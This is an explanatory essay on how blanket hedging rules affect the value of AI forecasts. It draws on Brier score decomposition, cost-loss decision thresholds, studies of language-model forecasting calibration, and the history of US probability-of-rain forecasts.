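# Costs of requiring AI models to hedge every statement about the future

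## What a hedge does to a forecast and to the person who uses it

People ask AI models whether a bill will pass, whether a shipment will arrive on time, or whether it is safe to plant this week. A hedge is any wording or number that signals that the answer may turn out wrong. A targeted hedge appears only, or more strongly, where the forecaster is less sure, while a blanket hedge takes the same form on every forecast. A rule that AI models must hedge every statement about the future is appealing because nobody knows the future, and because weather services, intelligence agencies and the UN climate panel attached uncertainty to their forecasts long before language models existed. Most of the rule's costs depend on how the model hedges, which the rule doesn't specify.

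Take a grower who asks a model about frost tonight, on an evening when the evidence supports a 90% chance. The model could obey the rule in any of these ways:

- with a fixed disclaimer, the same every evening: "There may be frost tonight. Forecasts are uncertain."
- with a vague probability word, meaning a word or phrase that stands for a chance: "Frost is likely tonight."
- with a number shrunk toward 50%: "There is a 70% chance of frost tonight."
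- with a calibrated number: "There is a 90% chance of frost tonight."

The grower learns nothing about tonight from the fixed disclaimer, because she would have read it on an evening with a 10% chance too. "Likely" separates tonight from an evening when the model would have written "unlikely", although she has to guess what chance the word stands for. The 70% understates the danger, but if the model always understates in the same way, someone who knows the pattern can work back to the 90%.

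### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when stated chances match outcomes, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) explain that users can accept such a forecaster's predictions at face value. They also point out that someone who announces the event's overall frequency (the base rate) every day is perfectly calibrated but "clearly useless as a forecaster" to anyone who already knows that frequency.

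A forecaster who always states the base rate lacks resolution, which is how far the stated chances separate the events that happen from those that do not. Suppose that over 100 nights the model's evidence supports a 90% chance of frost on 40 nights, 50% on 20 nights and 10% on the other 40, and that these chances are calibrated. Frost then comes on 36 of the 90% nights, 10 of the 50% nights and 4 of the 10% nights, or 50 nights in all. A forecaster who said "50%" every evening would be just as well calibrated, but would not help the grower tell which nights were more likely to bring frost.

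The usual measure of a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The calibrated forecasts for the 100 nights score 0.122, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

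The meteorologist Allan Murphy later split the score into three parts, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, defines each term. Reliability is calculated by grouping forecasts by their stated probability, squaring the gap between that probability and how often the event happened in each group, and averaging the results weighted by group size. Despite its name, this term measures miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. Resolution is the same kind of average, but of the squared gaps between each group's frequency and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it.

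For the 100 nights, uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and reliability is 0. The 90% and 10% groups each differ from the base rate by 0.4 and together make up 80% of the nights, so resolution is 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128. The score is 0 − 0.128 + 0.25 = 0.122. With the constant 50% forecast, resolution is 0 and the score is 0.25.

Resolution does not depend on whether the probability assigned to each group of forecasts is right. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who assigns 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that does not. These forecasts have the best possible resolution and the worst possible reliability term. A user who noticed the pattern could reverse every forecast and be right every time. Calibration can also improve without much gain in separation. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski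 and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a logarithmic scoring rule. Its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.043, but a measure of how well it ranked events above non-events rose only from 0.725 to 0.741.

Brier used the word "hedging" differently, to mean stating something other than what the forecaster thinks will happen in order to get a better verification score. His score removes that incentive. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and so best, when q equals p. By that standard, a rule that makes a model give less confident probabilities than the evidence supports forces it to hedge in Brier's sense too. When the evidence supports 90% and the model gives 70%, the expected score worsens by 0.2², or 0.04.

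### The action threshold

A score is an abstract way to compare forecasters, and the grower cares about her plants. Meteorologists have a simple model of her problem, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. She can protect at a cost C. If she does not protect and the event happens, she loses L. Now look only at the occasions when the probability is some value q. Protecting costs C every time. Not protecting costs L on a fraction q of those occasions, which averages out at q × L. So she should protect whenever C is less than q × L, or equivalently:

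protect when the probability is greater than C ÷ L

That ratio is her action threshold. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, which the user should take whenever the chance of the event is above 10%.

Thresholds vary a great deal between people, and the forecaster rarely knows them. Many are low: Richardson collects estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading fuel on aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. The main argument for giving a number is that everyone can compare it with their own threshold. At 15%, the road gritter will act, while someone with costlier protection and a higher threshold will not. The model is crude, as Richardson says, because it requires a numerical value for every consequence and assumes that people care only about their average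 expense over the long run. Neither is quite true for most people with one large decision to make.

The comparison also assumes that the stated probability is reliable. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes a user as taking a forecast at face value when she compares it with her cost-loss ratio without information about how reliable it is. Most people who ask a chatbot a question are in that position.

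### One hundred nights of frost

If covering the plants costs $20 and a frost on uncovered plants costs $100, the grower's threshold for covering them is a 20% chance of frost. The table shows what she pays when the same underlying forecasts are worded differently.

| What the grower receives | Brier score | Average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated numbers: 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.122 | 16 |
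| Numbers shrunk halfway to 50%, taken at face value: 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.154 | 20 |
| The same shrunk numbers, which the grower converts back | 0.122 | 16 |
| "It may happen", every night | 0.25 | 20 |

With calibrated numbers, she covers the plants on the 60 nights when the forecast chance of frost is 90% or 50%, which costs 1,200 dollars. She leaves them uncovered on the 40 nights at 10%, and four frosts cost her another 400, for a total of 1,600 dollars over 100 nights. With perfect forecasts, she would have covered the plants only on the 50 frosty nights, for 1,000 dollars.

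If every forecast is "It may happen", she can't distinguish the nights when frost is likely from the nights when it isn't. If she knows that half of all nights bring frost, her best policy is to cover the plants every night, at a cost of 20 a night. The Brier score of 0.25 also assumes that she reads the phrase as the base rate. A grower who took "may" to mean a one-in-ten chance would do worse, because she would never cover the plants and would lose an average of 50 a night.

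The shrunk numbers still differ from night to night, but if she takes them at face value, they help her no more than the fixed phrase. The 10% nights have become 30% nights, which is above her threshold, so she covers the plants on those nights too. Whether the shrunk numbers do harm depends on the user's threshold. Someone with a threshold between 30% and 70% makes the same decisions as with the calibrated numbers. People with thresholds between 10% and 30% protect too often, and those with thresholds between 70% and 90% protect too rarely.

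Shrinking a forecast toward 50% never moves it across 50%, so a test that only counts right and wrong answers will miss the problem. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows the same limitation with formulas for combining two probabilities. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, its formulas return values from 0.55 to 0.86, yet four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half.

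The Brier score does reflect the loss, and it can be interpreted in terms of money. Murphy showed, in a result that Richardson uses, that when people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the proportional improvement in Brier score over the base-rate forecast equals the share of the possible savings that those people collect together. In the frost example, the calibrated numbers would give them 51% of what a perfect forecaster could save them. They would get 38% by taking the shrunk numbers at face value and nothing from the fixed phrase. Real thresholds are not spread evenly, as Richardson's list suggests. Shrinking forecasts toward 50% works especially badly for rare events and low thresholds. It turns a 2% chance into 26%, which would lead every raisin grower, orchardist and road gritter on that list to take precautions every day.

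### What a user can undo

A grower who knows the model moves every number halfway to 50% can undo this by doubling the stated percentage and subtracting 50. The 70% becomes 90% and the 30% becomes 10%, so she is back to paying 16. Forecasters call this extremizing, moving a probability away from 50% by a fixed formula.

Murphy's split shows why this works. The shrunk numbers still sort the nights into the same three groups, so resolution stays at 0.128 and all the harm is in the reliability term, which rises from 0 to 0.032. Siegert shows that this term equals the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after each stated probability is replaced with the event's observed frequency when that probability was given, here 0.154 − 0.122. The fixed phrase, read as the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but loses all 0.128 of the resolution. Zhu and Ebert state in their guide to verifying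 probability forecasts that a statistical correction can always repair reliability, at least in principle, but cannot improve resolution.

Tammet and colleagues derive a similar correction for sources that distort their log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that an event happens to the chance that it doesn't). If each source overstates or understates its log-odds by a known factor k, weighting each report by 1/k corrects the distortion exactly.

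To undo the hedge, the grower needs either the formula or a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes to estimate it, and a person who asks one question has neither. The formula must also give different results for different forecasts. A model that never went above 80%, for instance, would give 80% both when its evidence supported 85% and when it supported 99%, and the grower could not calculate the original figure from the 80%.

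Probability words lose information in this second way, by coarsening, which replaces exact probabilities with a few broad categories. How much the user loses depends on where the category boundaries fall. Suppose the model uses "likely" for the 90% and 50% nights and "unlikely" for the rest. The grower covers the plants on every "likely" night and pays 16, as she did with the full numbers. If the model instead uses "likely" only for the 90% nights and "possible" for all others, frost follows "possible" on 14 nights out of 60, or 23%, which is just above her threshold. She then covers the plants every night and pays 20. Once she knows how often frost follows each word, the two vocabularies have the same Brier score, 0.143, so a developer who compared only the scores would have no reason to prefer the first, which saves the grower 4.

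### When a hedge pays

None of this makes flat statements a good idea. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy as writing that leaving uncertainty out of forecasts generally results in "the largest possible reduction in quality and value." The frost example partly supports him. Suppose the model only ever answers "frost" or "no frost", and gives "no frost" on the 50% nights. A grower who acts on these answers pays 22 a night, more than if she had covered the plants every night. But the flat answers get a better Brier score than always saying "there may be frost", 0.18 against 0.25, because they sort the nights into two groups. If the model replaced both answers with "there may be frost" to obey a hedging rule, that information would be lost.

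A hedge helps most clearly when the model is overconfident. Suppose the model gives 98% to a set of events that happen 70% of the time, and that protection costs 80 against a loss of 100. Protection is then worth buying only when the chance of loss is above 80%. A user who takes the 98% at face value buys it every time and pays 80. Without it, she would lose 100 seven times out of ten, an average of 70, so following the forecast costs her an extra 10 on average each time.

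Shrinking the forecast halfway from 98% to 50% gives 74%, which is below her threshold, so she would have left things alone and paid 70. The Brier score for these forecasts improves from 0.288 to 0.212, close to the 0.21 that a calibrated 70% forecast would score. The same formula therefore costs the frost grower 4 a night and saves this user 10 each time. Which case is typical depends on whether the model's raw numbers are too extreme or too close to 50%, and by how much, which has to be measured.

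A verbal disclaimer would have been a weaker remedy. "This forecast may be wrong" is true of the 98% figure, but the user needs to know that the real chance is below 80%, and she can't learn that from the disclaimer. If she lowers the figure to 90% to be safe, she still protects and still overpays. Someone with a cheap precaution and a threshold of 20% would be right to protect at both 98% and 70%, so the hedge makes no difference to her decision.

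### A phrase that never varies

A person can learn from a signal only if it varies with the facts. If a model attaches "I could be wrong" to every forecast, those forecasts are correct just as often as forecasts overall, so someone who reads the phrase learns nothing about whether a particular forecast is correct.

DeGroot and Fienberg make this idea precise. Among well-calibrated forecasters, A is at least as refined as B if someone with no further knowledge of the weather could use a random procedure to turn A's forecasts into forecasts with B's record. Anyone can replace the varied frost forecasts with a constant 50%, but nobody can recover the varied forecasts from the constant one without knowing more about the weather. Every other calibrated forecaster is therefore at least as refined as the one who always repeats the base rate.

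In a milder and probably more common case, the disclaimer follows a number instead of replacing it, as in "90%, but forecasts are uncertain". The number keeps all its resolution, and a reader who skips the disclaimer loses nothing. Likewise, "no frost tonight, though I could be wrong" is as informative as "no frost tonight".

However, readers may not skip the disclaimer. Even though it carries no information about which forecasts to trust, it can lower their trust in all of them, so that they shrink the forecasts themselves. If the disclaimer leads the frost grower to move each calibrated forecast halfway to 50%, she covers the plants every night and her costs rise from 16 to 20. If it leads the user of the 98% forecasts to do the same, her costs fall from 80 to 70. A user who does not already know how good the model is cannot tell from the disclaimer whether discounting the forecasts will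 help or hurt her.

There is some evidence that hedged wording makes people rely less on an AI's answers. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which people answered questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges made them less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with its answers, but more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy came from people following wrong answers less often. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but…", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so the wording seems to matter even when the content is nearly the same.

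General caution can also lead to under-reliance, where people reject advice that is right. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which people classified images with advice from a mock AI whose quality dropped partway through. Some participants were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, while the others received neutral information. The sceptical instruction made people perform worse, although Peters and Scharlau had expected it to help while the advice was poor. Reported trust and distrust did not differ between the groups. The result applies only loosely to hedged forecasts, because sorting images is not forecasting and a single instruction at the start is not a disclaimer on every answer. Still, the instruction resembled a blanket hedge in that it gave people a reason to doubt the advice without helping them decide which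 advice to doubt.

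## Language models' numerical forecasts: too cautious or too confident?

Shrinking every forecast toward 50% costs the frost grower money but saves money for someone who relies on an overconfident model. To find out whether real models are overconfident, researchers ask them for probabilities and compare the answers with what happened. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their results conflict.

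### How accurate the forecasts are

ForecastBench is a regularly updated set of yes-or-no questions about the future. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others from data series such as share prices. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

By late 2025 the best systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs around OpenAI's o3 model and a news search. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median and 0.1451 for the median of a public survey. The gap between the system and the superforecasters is small enough to be due to chance. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating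 of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports 71.0 for a newer system and 70.9 for the superforecasters on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

The small human baseline limits how much these ties mean. An average of eight superforecasters answered each of the 498 questions, and some questions had only three. The questions date from July 2024, and newer systems answer different ones, so Murphy has to adjust for difficulty and advises caution about the comparison. Unadjusted Brier scores are even harder to compare. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for superforecasters, far worse than the 0.1110 they scored on ForecastBench, presumably because the questions were different.

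Prediction markets are harder to beat. On questions about politics, economics and technology from heavily traded markets, the market price scored 0.1106 and the AIA Forecaster 0.1258 (lower is better). Yet a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so its forecasts contained information missing from the market price. Forecasts this good vary with the evidence in ways that could help a user, but these scores alone don't show whether the forecasts are too close to 50% or too far from it.

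### A forecaster that seemed too cautious

The AIA Forecaster runs its model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news and produces a probability. A supervising model then looks for disagreements between the runs, searches again to settle them, and can revise the average probability if it is confident in the change. Finally, a fixed formula pushes the result away from 50%.

Alur and colleagues added the last step because they think language models are too cautious. In their account, a model will often give 60% to an event whose true chance is 85%, or 95% to something that is certain. They suggest that the cause is "likely" training on human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the kind of answers people rate highly, but they did not test this. They also tried asking for bolder forecasts in the prompt, but found that such changes mostly didn't work.

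The clearest example is a question from July 2024 about whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model's reasoning started from the record having stood for 14 years, which implied a chance of about 0.13% that it would fall in any given week. It then added that swimmers break records mostly at major meets, that one was about to begin in Paris, and that Wikipedia, which would settle the question, might be updated. The model cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns," and Cielo still held the record a month later.

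This is plain hedging, since the 98% estimate already accounted for the risks. But it is hard to say that 97% was too low. The month included the Paris Olympics, which put the record in more danger than usual, and one outcome cannot distinguish a 97% chance from a 99% chance. The cut from 98% to 97% also barely changed the Brier score for this question, which rose from 0.0004 to 0.0009. It would matter more to someone who stood to lose if the record fell, because the stated risk rose by half, from 2% to 3%. Some of the action thresholds that Richardson collected are that low.

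Alur and colleagues' other example is weaker evidence of excessive caution, because the model's final forecast was close to the base rate. Asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, the model started from a historical frequency of about 61%, went up to 62%, and then went down to 60%, citing interest rates and thin summer trading. The index rose, as it does in most months.

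### The extremizing formula

The correction raises the odds, the ratio whose logarithm is the log-odds, to a fixed power:

new odds = (old odds)^√3, where √3 is about 1.73

A forecast of 60% has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Raising these odds to the power 1.73 gives about 2.02, or a probability of 67%. The same calculation changes 85% to 95%, 97% to 99.8%, and 40% to 33%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

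Raising the odds to a power multiplies the log-odds by that power, and statisticians call this kind of correction Platt scaling. The full version also adds a constant to the log-odds, which shifts all the forecasts up or down together. With no constant, a coefficient above 1 extremizes forecasts, moving them away from 50%, and a coefficient below 1 shrinks them toward 50%.

On the 498 questions, the formula cut the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, about 6%. The gain was entirely in reliability, not resolution, as when the frost grower converts her shrunk numbers back. Most of it came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Forecasts near 0% or 100% had little room to improve.

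The improvement shows that the system's forecasts were too close to 50% on these questions. Moving a forecast from 60% to 67% lowers the average Brier score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time, the midpoint between the two figures. For a move from 85% to 95%, the break-even point is 90%. The forecasts were much less shrunk toward 50% than in the example of an 85% event forecast at 60%, which would take a coefficient of about 4.3 to correct.

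The best coefficient depended somewhat on the questions used to fit it. Alur and colleagues took √3 from earlier work to avoid tuning the formula to the test. When they fitted the coefficient to the benchmark's own questions, leaving each question out of the fit used to test it, the score improved slightly further, to 0.1071. When they fitted it to an older set of forecasting questions, the score was 0.1104, and nearly half of the gain disappeared.

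### Averaging as a rival explanation

The improvement starts from a score of 0.1140, which comes from averaging the forecasts of ten runs, and averaging pulls forecasts toward the middle. Suppose one run finds a decisive news report and forecasts 95%, while another misses it and forecasts 60%. Their average is 77.5%, although anyone who had read everything both runs found would say at least 95%. Random error has a similar effect near the ends of the scale. If the evidence supports 97%, a run can err upward by at most 3 points but downward by far more, so the errors do not cancel out.

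Alur and colleagues took the coefficient √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden, who proposed it in 2022 for combining the forecasts of several experts. It was not an estimate of how much more cautious human feedback makes a language model.

The superforecasters provide the best check, because they were not trained on human ratings of chatbot answers. When Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' median forecast, it helped there too, and the best coefficient was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Pooling several people's forecasts was enough to leave the result too close to 50%.

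The best coefficient for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, so its forecasts needed a stronger correction than the human ones did. Some of the difference could be caution that the model learned in training. It could also come from the pooling, since the AI forecasts were means of ten runs of one model and the human ones were medians of about eight people's forecasts. The gain in Brier score shows that the pooled forecasts were too cautious, but it doesn't show whether any single run was.

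### The same formula on another model

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, bears on the question of single runs. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. The paper is mainly about making forecasts of related events agree with one another, and it tried the √3 formula as a simple alternative to its own method. The formula made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

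These appear to be single forecasts, since Yuan and colleagues give the uncorrected score of 0.1517 for one run per question, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. The result therefore fits the idea that averaging creates much of the caution and that single runs have less of it, or none. But the model, the questions and the prompt all differ from those in the earlier study, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. The prompt told GPT-5.1 that its score would penalize overconfidence, which may have made its forecasts more cautious, yet they still did not benefit from extremizing. The change is also small, at 1.7%, and the paper's significance tests compare its main method with each alternative, not the corrected forecasts with the uncorrected ones. Separating the two explanations would require applying the formula to one model's single runs and to their average on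 the same questions.

Yuan and colleagues also tried several mild forms of shrinkage. Pulling each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions improved the Brier score by 0.9% or 1.6%, depending on how they set the strength of the pull, and pulling all forecasts toward zero improved it by 1.2%. A version that worked on log-odds worsened it by 2.3%. None of these is quite the same as moving forecasts toward 50%, and the effects are too small to base a policy on, but they suggest that GPT-5.1's raw forecasts were not far too cautious.

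Murphy found that the right correction for the same forecaster can change with the questions. His system averages five runs, and he used the data to set how far to shrink the average toward 50%. The best amount was zero on ForecastBench, but some shrinkage helped on 113 questions from a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. A separate calibration step, which could have moved the forecasts in either direction, made no significant difference on ForecastBench.

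### Overconfidence on KalshiBench

The strongest evidence of overconfidence comes from Nel, who built a benchmark called KalshiBench from questions on Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. He gave five models 300 of these questions, all of which closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. He asked for a yes-or-no answer and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance of "yes", and told the models to be calibrated.

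Nel's measure of calibration error averages the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, without squaring them as the reliability term of the Brier score does. It ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which would mean that GPT-5.2's probabilities were off by an average of about 40 percentage points. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gave the base rate of 40%.

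A misunderstanding probably inflated the larger errors. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet 299 of its numbers were 50% or higher. It seems to have given the probability that its own answer was right, so "no, 95" meant a 95% chance of "no", but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance of "yes". Nel's counts imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same on at least 161 questions, Kimi-K2 on at least 141 and Qwen3-235B on at least 108. Claude did so on as few as 14, which must explain part of its lead. The misunderstanding also undermines Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, because that conclusion is based largely on GPT-5.2's figure.

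Nel also reports how often each model's answers were right at different confidence levels, and those figures are valid whichever meaning of the number a model used.

| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Answers that were right | Right when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 85.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
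| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 67.6% |

All five models were still overconfident, but by 4 to 16 points on average instead of up to 40. When their confidence was above 90%, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

The last column matters more for a hedging rule. DeepSeek's most confident answers were right far more often than its answers overall, and Claude's were right about 10 points more often. Kimi's and Qwen's most confident answers were right about as often as their answers overall. A user who saw Qwen give 95% to one answer and 60% to another had little reason to trust the first more, so a phrase that hid the difference would have withheld little useful information. Some of these groups contain only a few dozen forecasts, so the figures, especially DeepSeek's, could easily change with another set of questions.

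Nel suggests that training on human feedback made these models overconfident, because people may find uncertain answers less helpful and rate them lower. Alur and colleagues attribute the AIA Forecaster's excessive caution to the same kind of training. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tests its own, so neither should be given much weight.

The systems also differed in their access to news. Nel's models received only the question and the rules for settling it, while the AIA Forecaster could search. When Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live market questions with search switched off, its Brier score rose from 0.1002 to 0.3609, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. Without the news, the system made confident mistakes. On ForecastBench, where recent news seems to matter less, removing search raised the score only from 0.1140 to 0.1230.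 A model without recent news may underestimate how much could have changed, and on questions about current events this can outweigh any caution it learned in training.

### Confidence at the World Cup

The 2026 football World Cup let researchers test models' confidence on many similar events. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to forecast all 104 matches, with and without web search, in two styles of prompt and at three points before kickoff. They recorded all 8,736 forecasts before the matches began, so the results could not have leaked to the models. With web search, the best model's forecasts two hours before kickoff did about as well as the bookmakers' closing odds.

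For each match, a model gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and rated its overall confidence in the forecast from 0 to 1. This rating is not a probability of being right, and models use the scale differently, so Schröder and colleagues ranked the ratings separately for each model, prompt style and search condition, and grouped the forecasts by rank. The outcome the model considered most likely came true 49.8% of the time in the lowest-confidence group and 73.1% of the time in the highest. The Brier score, which for three outcomes runs from 0 (best) to 2, improved from 0.620 to 0.423 between the same two groups.

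A fan who read "football is unpredictable" under every forecast, with no other information about the model's confidence, would not know whether a given pick was close to a coin toss or right nearly three times in four. The confidence rating may partly repeat what the probabilities already show, since a heavy favourite wins more often than a slight one. If so, users who see the probabilities need the rating less, but it is still very useful to those who see only the predicted winner.

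The match probabilities were neither consistently too cautious nor consistently too confident. The models gave draws an average chance of 24.7%, and 27.9% of matches were drawn, a gap that chance could easily produce over 104 matches. Schröder and colleagues checked calibration on the average of the seven models' forecasts. Averaging can make forecasts too cautious, but these were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.943, so averaging barely changed them. This fits the explanation for the AIA Forecaster's caution, which is that disagreement between its runs pulled the average toward 50%.

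### Training on what happened

Developers can train a model directly on outcomes to improve its calibration, without first settling what caused the bias. Turtel and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, using 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts, each time reasoning about the articles and giving a probability. A scoring rule then compared each forecast with the outcome, and no person judged whether the answers sounded helpful or suitably modest. Training made the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

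The reward has to be a proper scoring rule, which favours a forecaster who states the probability it believes. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It is always zero or negative, and higher is better.

Suppose a model trained on log scores makes two attempts at a question, forecasting 60% and 90%. If the event happens, the forecasts score −0.51 and −0.11. The 90% forecast is 0.20 above the average of the two, so training reinforces it. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are −0.92 and −2.30, and the 90% forecast is 0.69 below the average. Over many similar questions, the reward favours 90% only if the events happen more than about 77% of the time. If they happen 70% of the time, it favours 60%. Training on log scores can therefore make a model bolder where its evidence is good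 and more careful where it is poor.

Training with the log score cut calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 and the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 on 965 new questions. The four other proper scoring rules that Turtel and colleagues tried also improved calibration. Training on the Brier score reduced calibration error to 0.057, while a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced it only to 0.095. The study used one base model and, for the main comparison, one training run per rule, so the ranking of the rules is less certain than the overall improvement.

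The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which makes sense because only 28.5% of the events in the question set happened. This shift also shows a kind of error that no adjustment symmetric around 50% can fix. If a model gives 40% to events that happen 25% of the time and 60% to events that happen 50% of the time, its forecasts are all too high. Shrinking them toward 50% would correct the second group but make the first worse, and extremizing them, or moving them away from 50%, would do the reverse.

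### What a uniform shift toward caution would do

The table shows how four groups of forecasts would change if a developer obeyed a hedging rule by moving every probability halfway to 50%, as in the frost example. The last two groups are the KalshiBench answers in which each model was more than 90% confident. The final columns show the squared gap between the stated chance and the actual frequency, which is what the group adds to the reliability term of its Brier score.

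| Group of forecasts | Stated chance | How often right | After the shift | Squared gap before | Squared gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too cautious (illustration) | 60% | 67% | 55% | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Calibrated (illustration) | 90% | 90% | 70% | 0 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.2, most confident answers | 96% | 72% | 73% | 0.058 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, most confident answers | 94% | 85% | 72% | 0.008 | 0.017 |

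The shift would add to the existing error of a system like the AIA Forecaster before its correction. A calibrated model would become less accurate, especially on its most confident forecasts. GPT-5.2's most confident answers would come out almost exactly right, but by luck, since the rule doesn't account for how overconfident the model is.

The shift is too strong for DeepSeek's best answers. They were right 85% of the time, and the shift lowers their stated confidence from 94% to 72%, making them clearly underconfident instead of somewhat overconfident. Someone with an action threshold of 80% should act on these answers but would not after the shift. A developer who looked only at DeepSeek's average, which was overconfident by 9 points, would miss this and conclude that the model needed more caution.

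A developer can fit a correction to a model's forecasting record and refit it when the model, its access to search or the kind of question changes. Unlike a rule that always requires more caution, which can move forecasts in only one direction, this correction can move them up, down or not at all.

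## Weather forecasts: probabilities on every forecast

A developer needs a long record of forecasts and outcomes to correct a model's probabilities. Weather services have kept such records for decades. The US Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began including a chance of rain in its routine public forecasts in the 1960s, and its experience is the strongest argument for requiring a statement of uncertainty with every forecast.

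### How the rule began

In a June 1965 memo, George Cressman, who directed the Bureau's meteorological services, told its regional offices that the public should know how uncertain a forecast was. He thought most people would struggle with accuracy statistics, so he proposed to use "the language of probability." *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints the memo and describes the trial that followed in the western states. From October 1965 to March 1966, forecasters at 26 local stations and six larger centres made daily forecasts of the chance of rain, which the Bureau did not release to the public.

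The Bureau scored these forecasts by how much they improved on the Brier score of a forecaster who always gave the local base rate for the time of year. Repeating the base rate every day would therefore have scored zero, although it would have satisfied a rule that only required forecasters to express some uncertainty. Forecasters at a second group of stations were instructed first to make their numbers reliable, and then to use as many high and low values as they could without losing that reliability. Local forecasters improved on the base rate by an average of 21% for the first 36 hours and 6% for the next 36.

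Public forecasts began to include probabilities in the spring of 1966, according to *The Effect of Varying the Probability Threshold for Mentioning Precipitation* (1973). Forecasters mentioned rain in the text only when its chance reached 30%, a little above its usual frequency in the eastern states, so a reader who needed to act at 15% had to check the numerical probability.

### What "30% chance of rain" means

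The number is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch of rain will fall at a particular measuring point during the forecast period, as Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, explains. People can easily mistake it for the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which is usually higher. The meteorologist Edward Epstein worked out how much higher in 1966, using a simplified model in which circular storms are scattered at random around a circular forecast area. If Q is the size of a storm divided by the size of the forecast area, then:

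1 − area chance = (1 − point chance)^((1 + 1/√Q)²)

Suppose the chance of rain at the rain gauge is 30%. If storms are a hundred times larger than the forecast area, the chance of rain somewhere in the area is 35%, so confusing the two chances hardly matters. If storms are the same size as the area, the chance of rain somewhere in it is 76%.

Forecasters misunderstood the chance of rain too. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, mention a survey of almost 700 forecasters, many of whom didn't use the official definition. They also asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. On 59 of 770 occasions, the forecasters gave the whole area a lower chance than one of the gauges inside it, which can't be right because rain at a gauge is also rain in the area.

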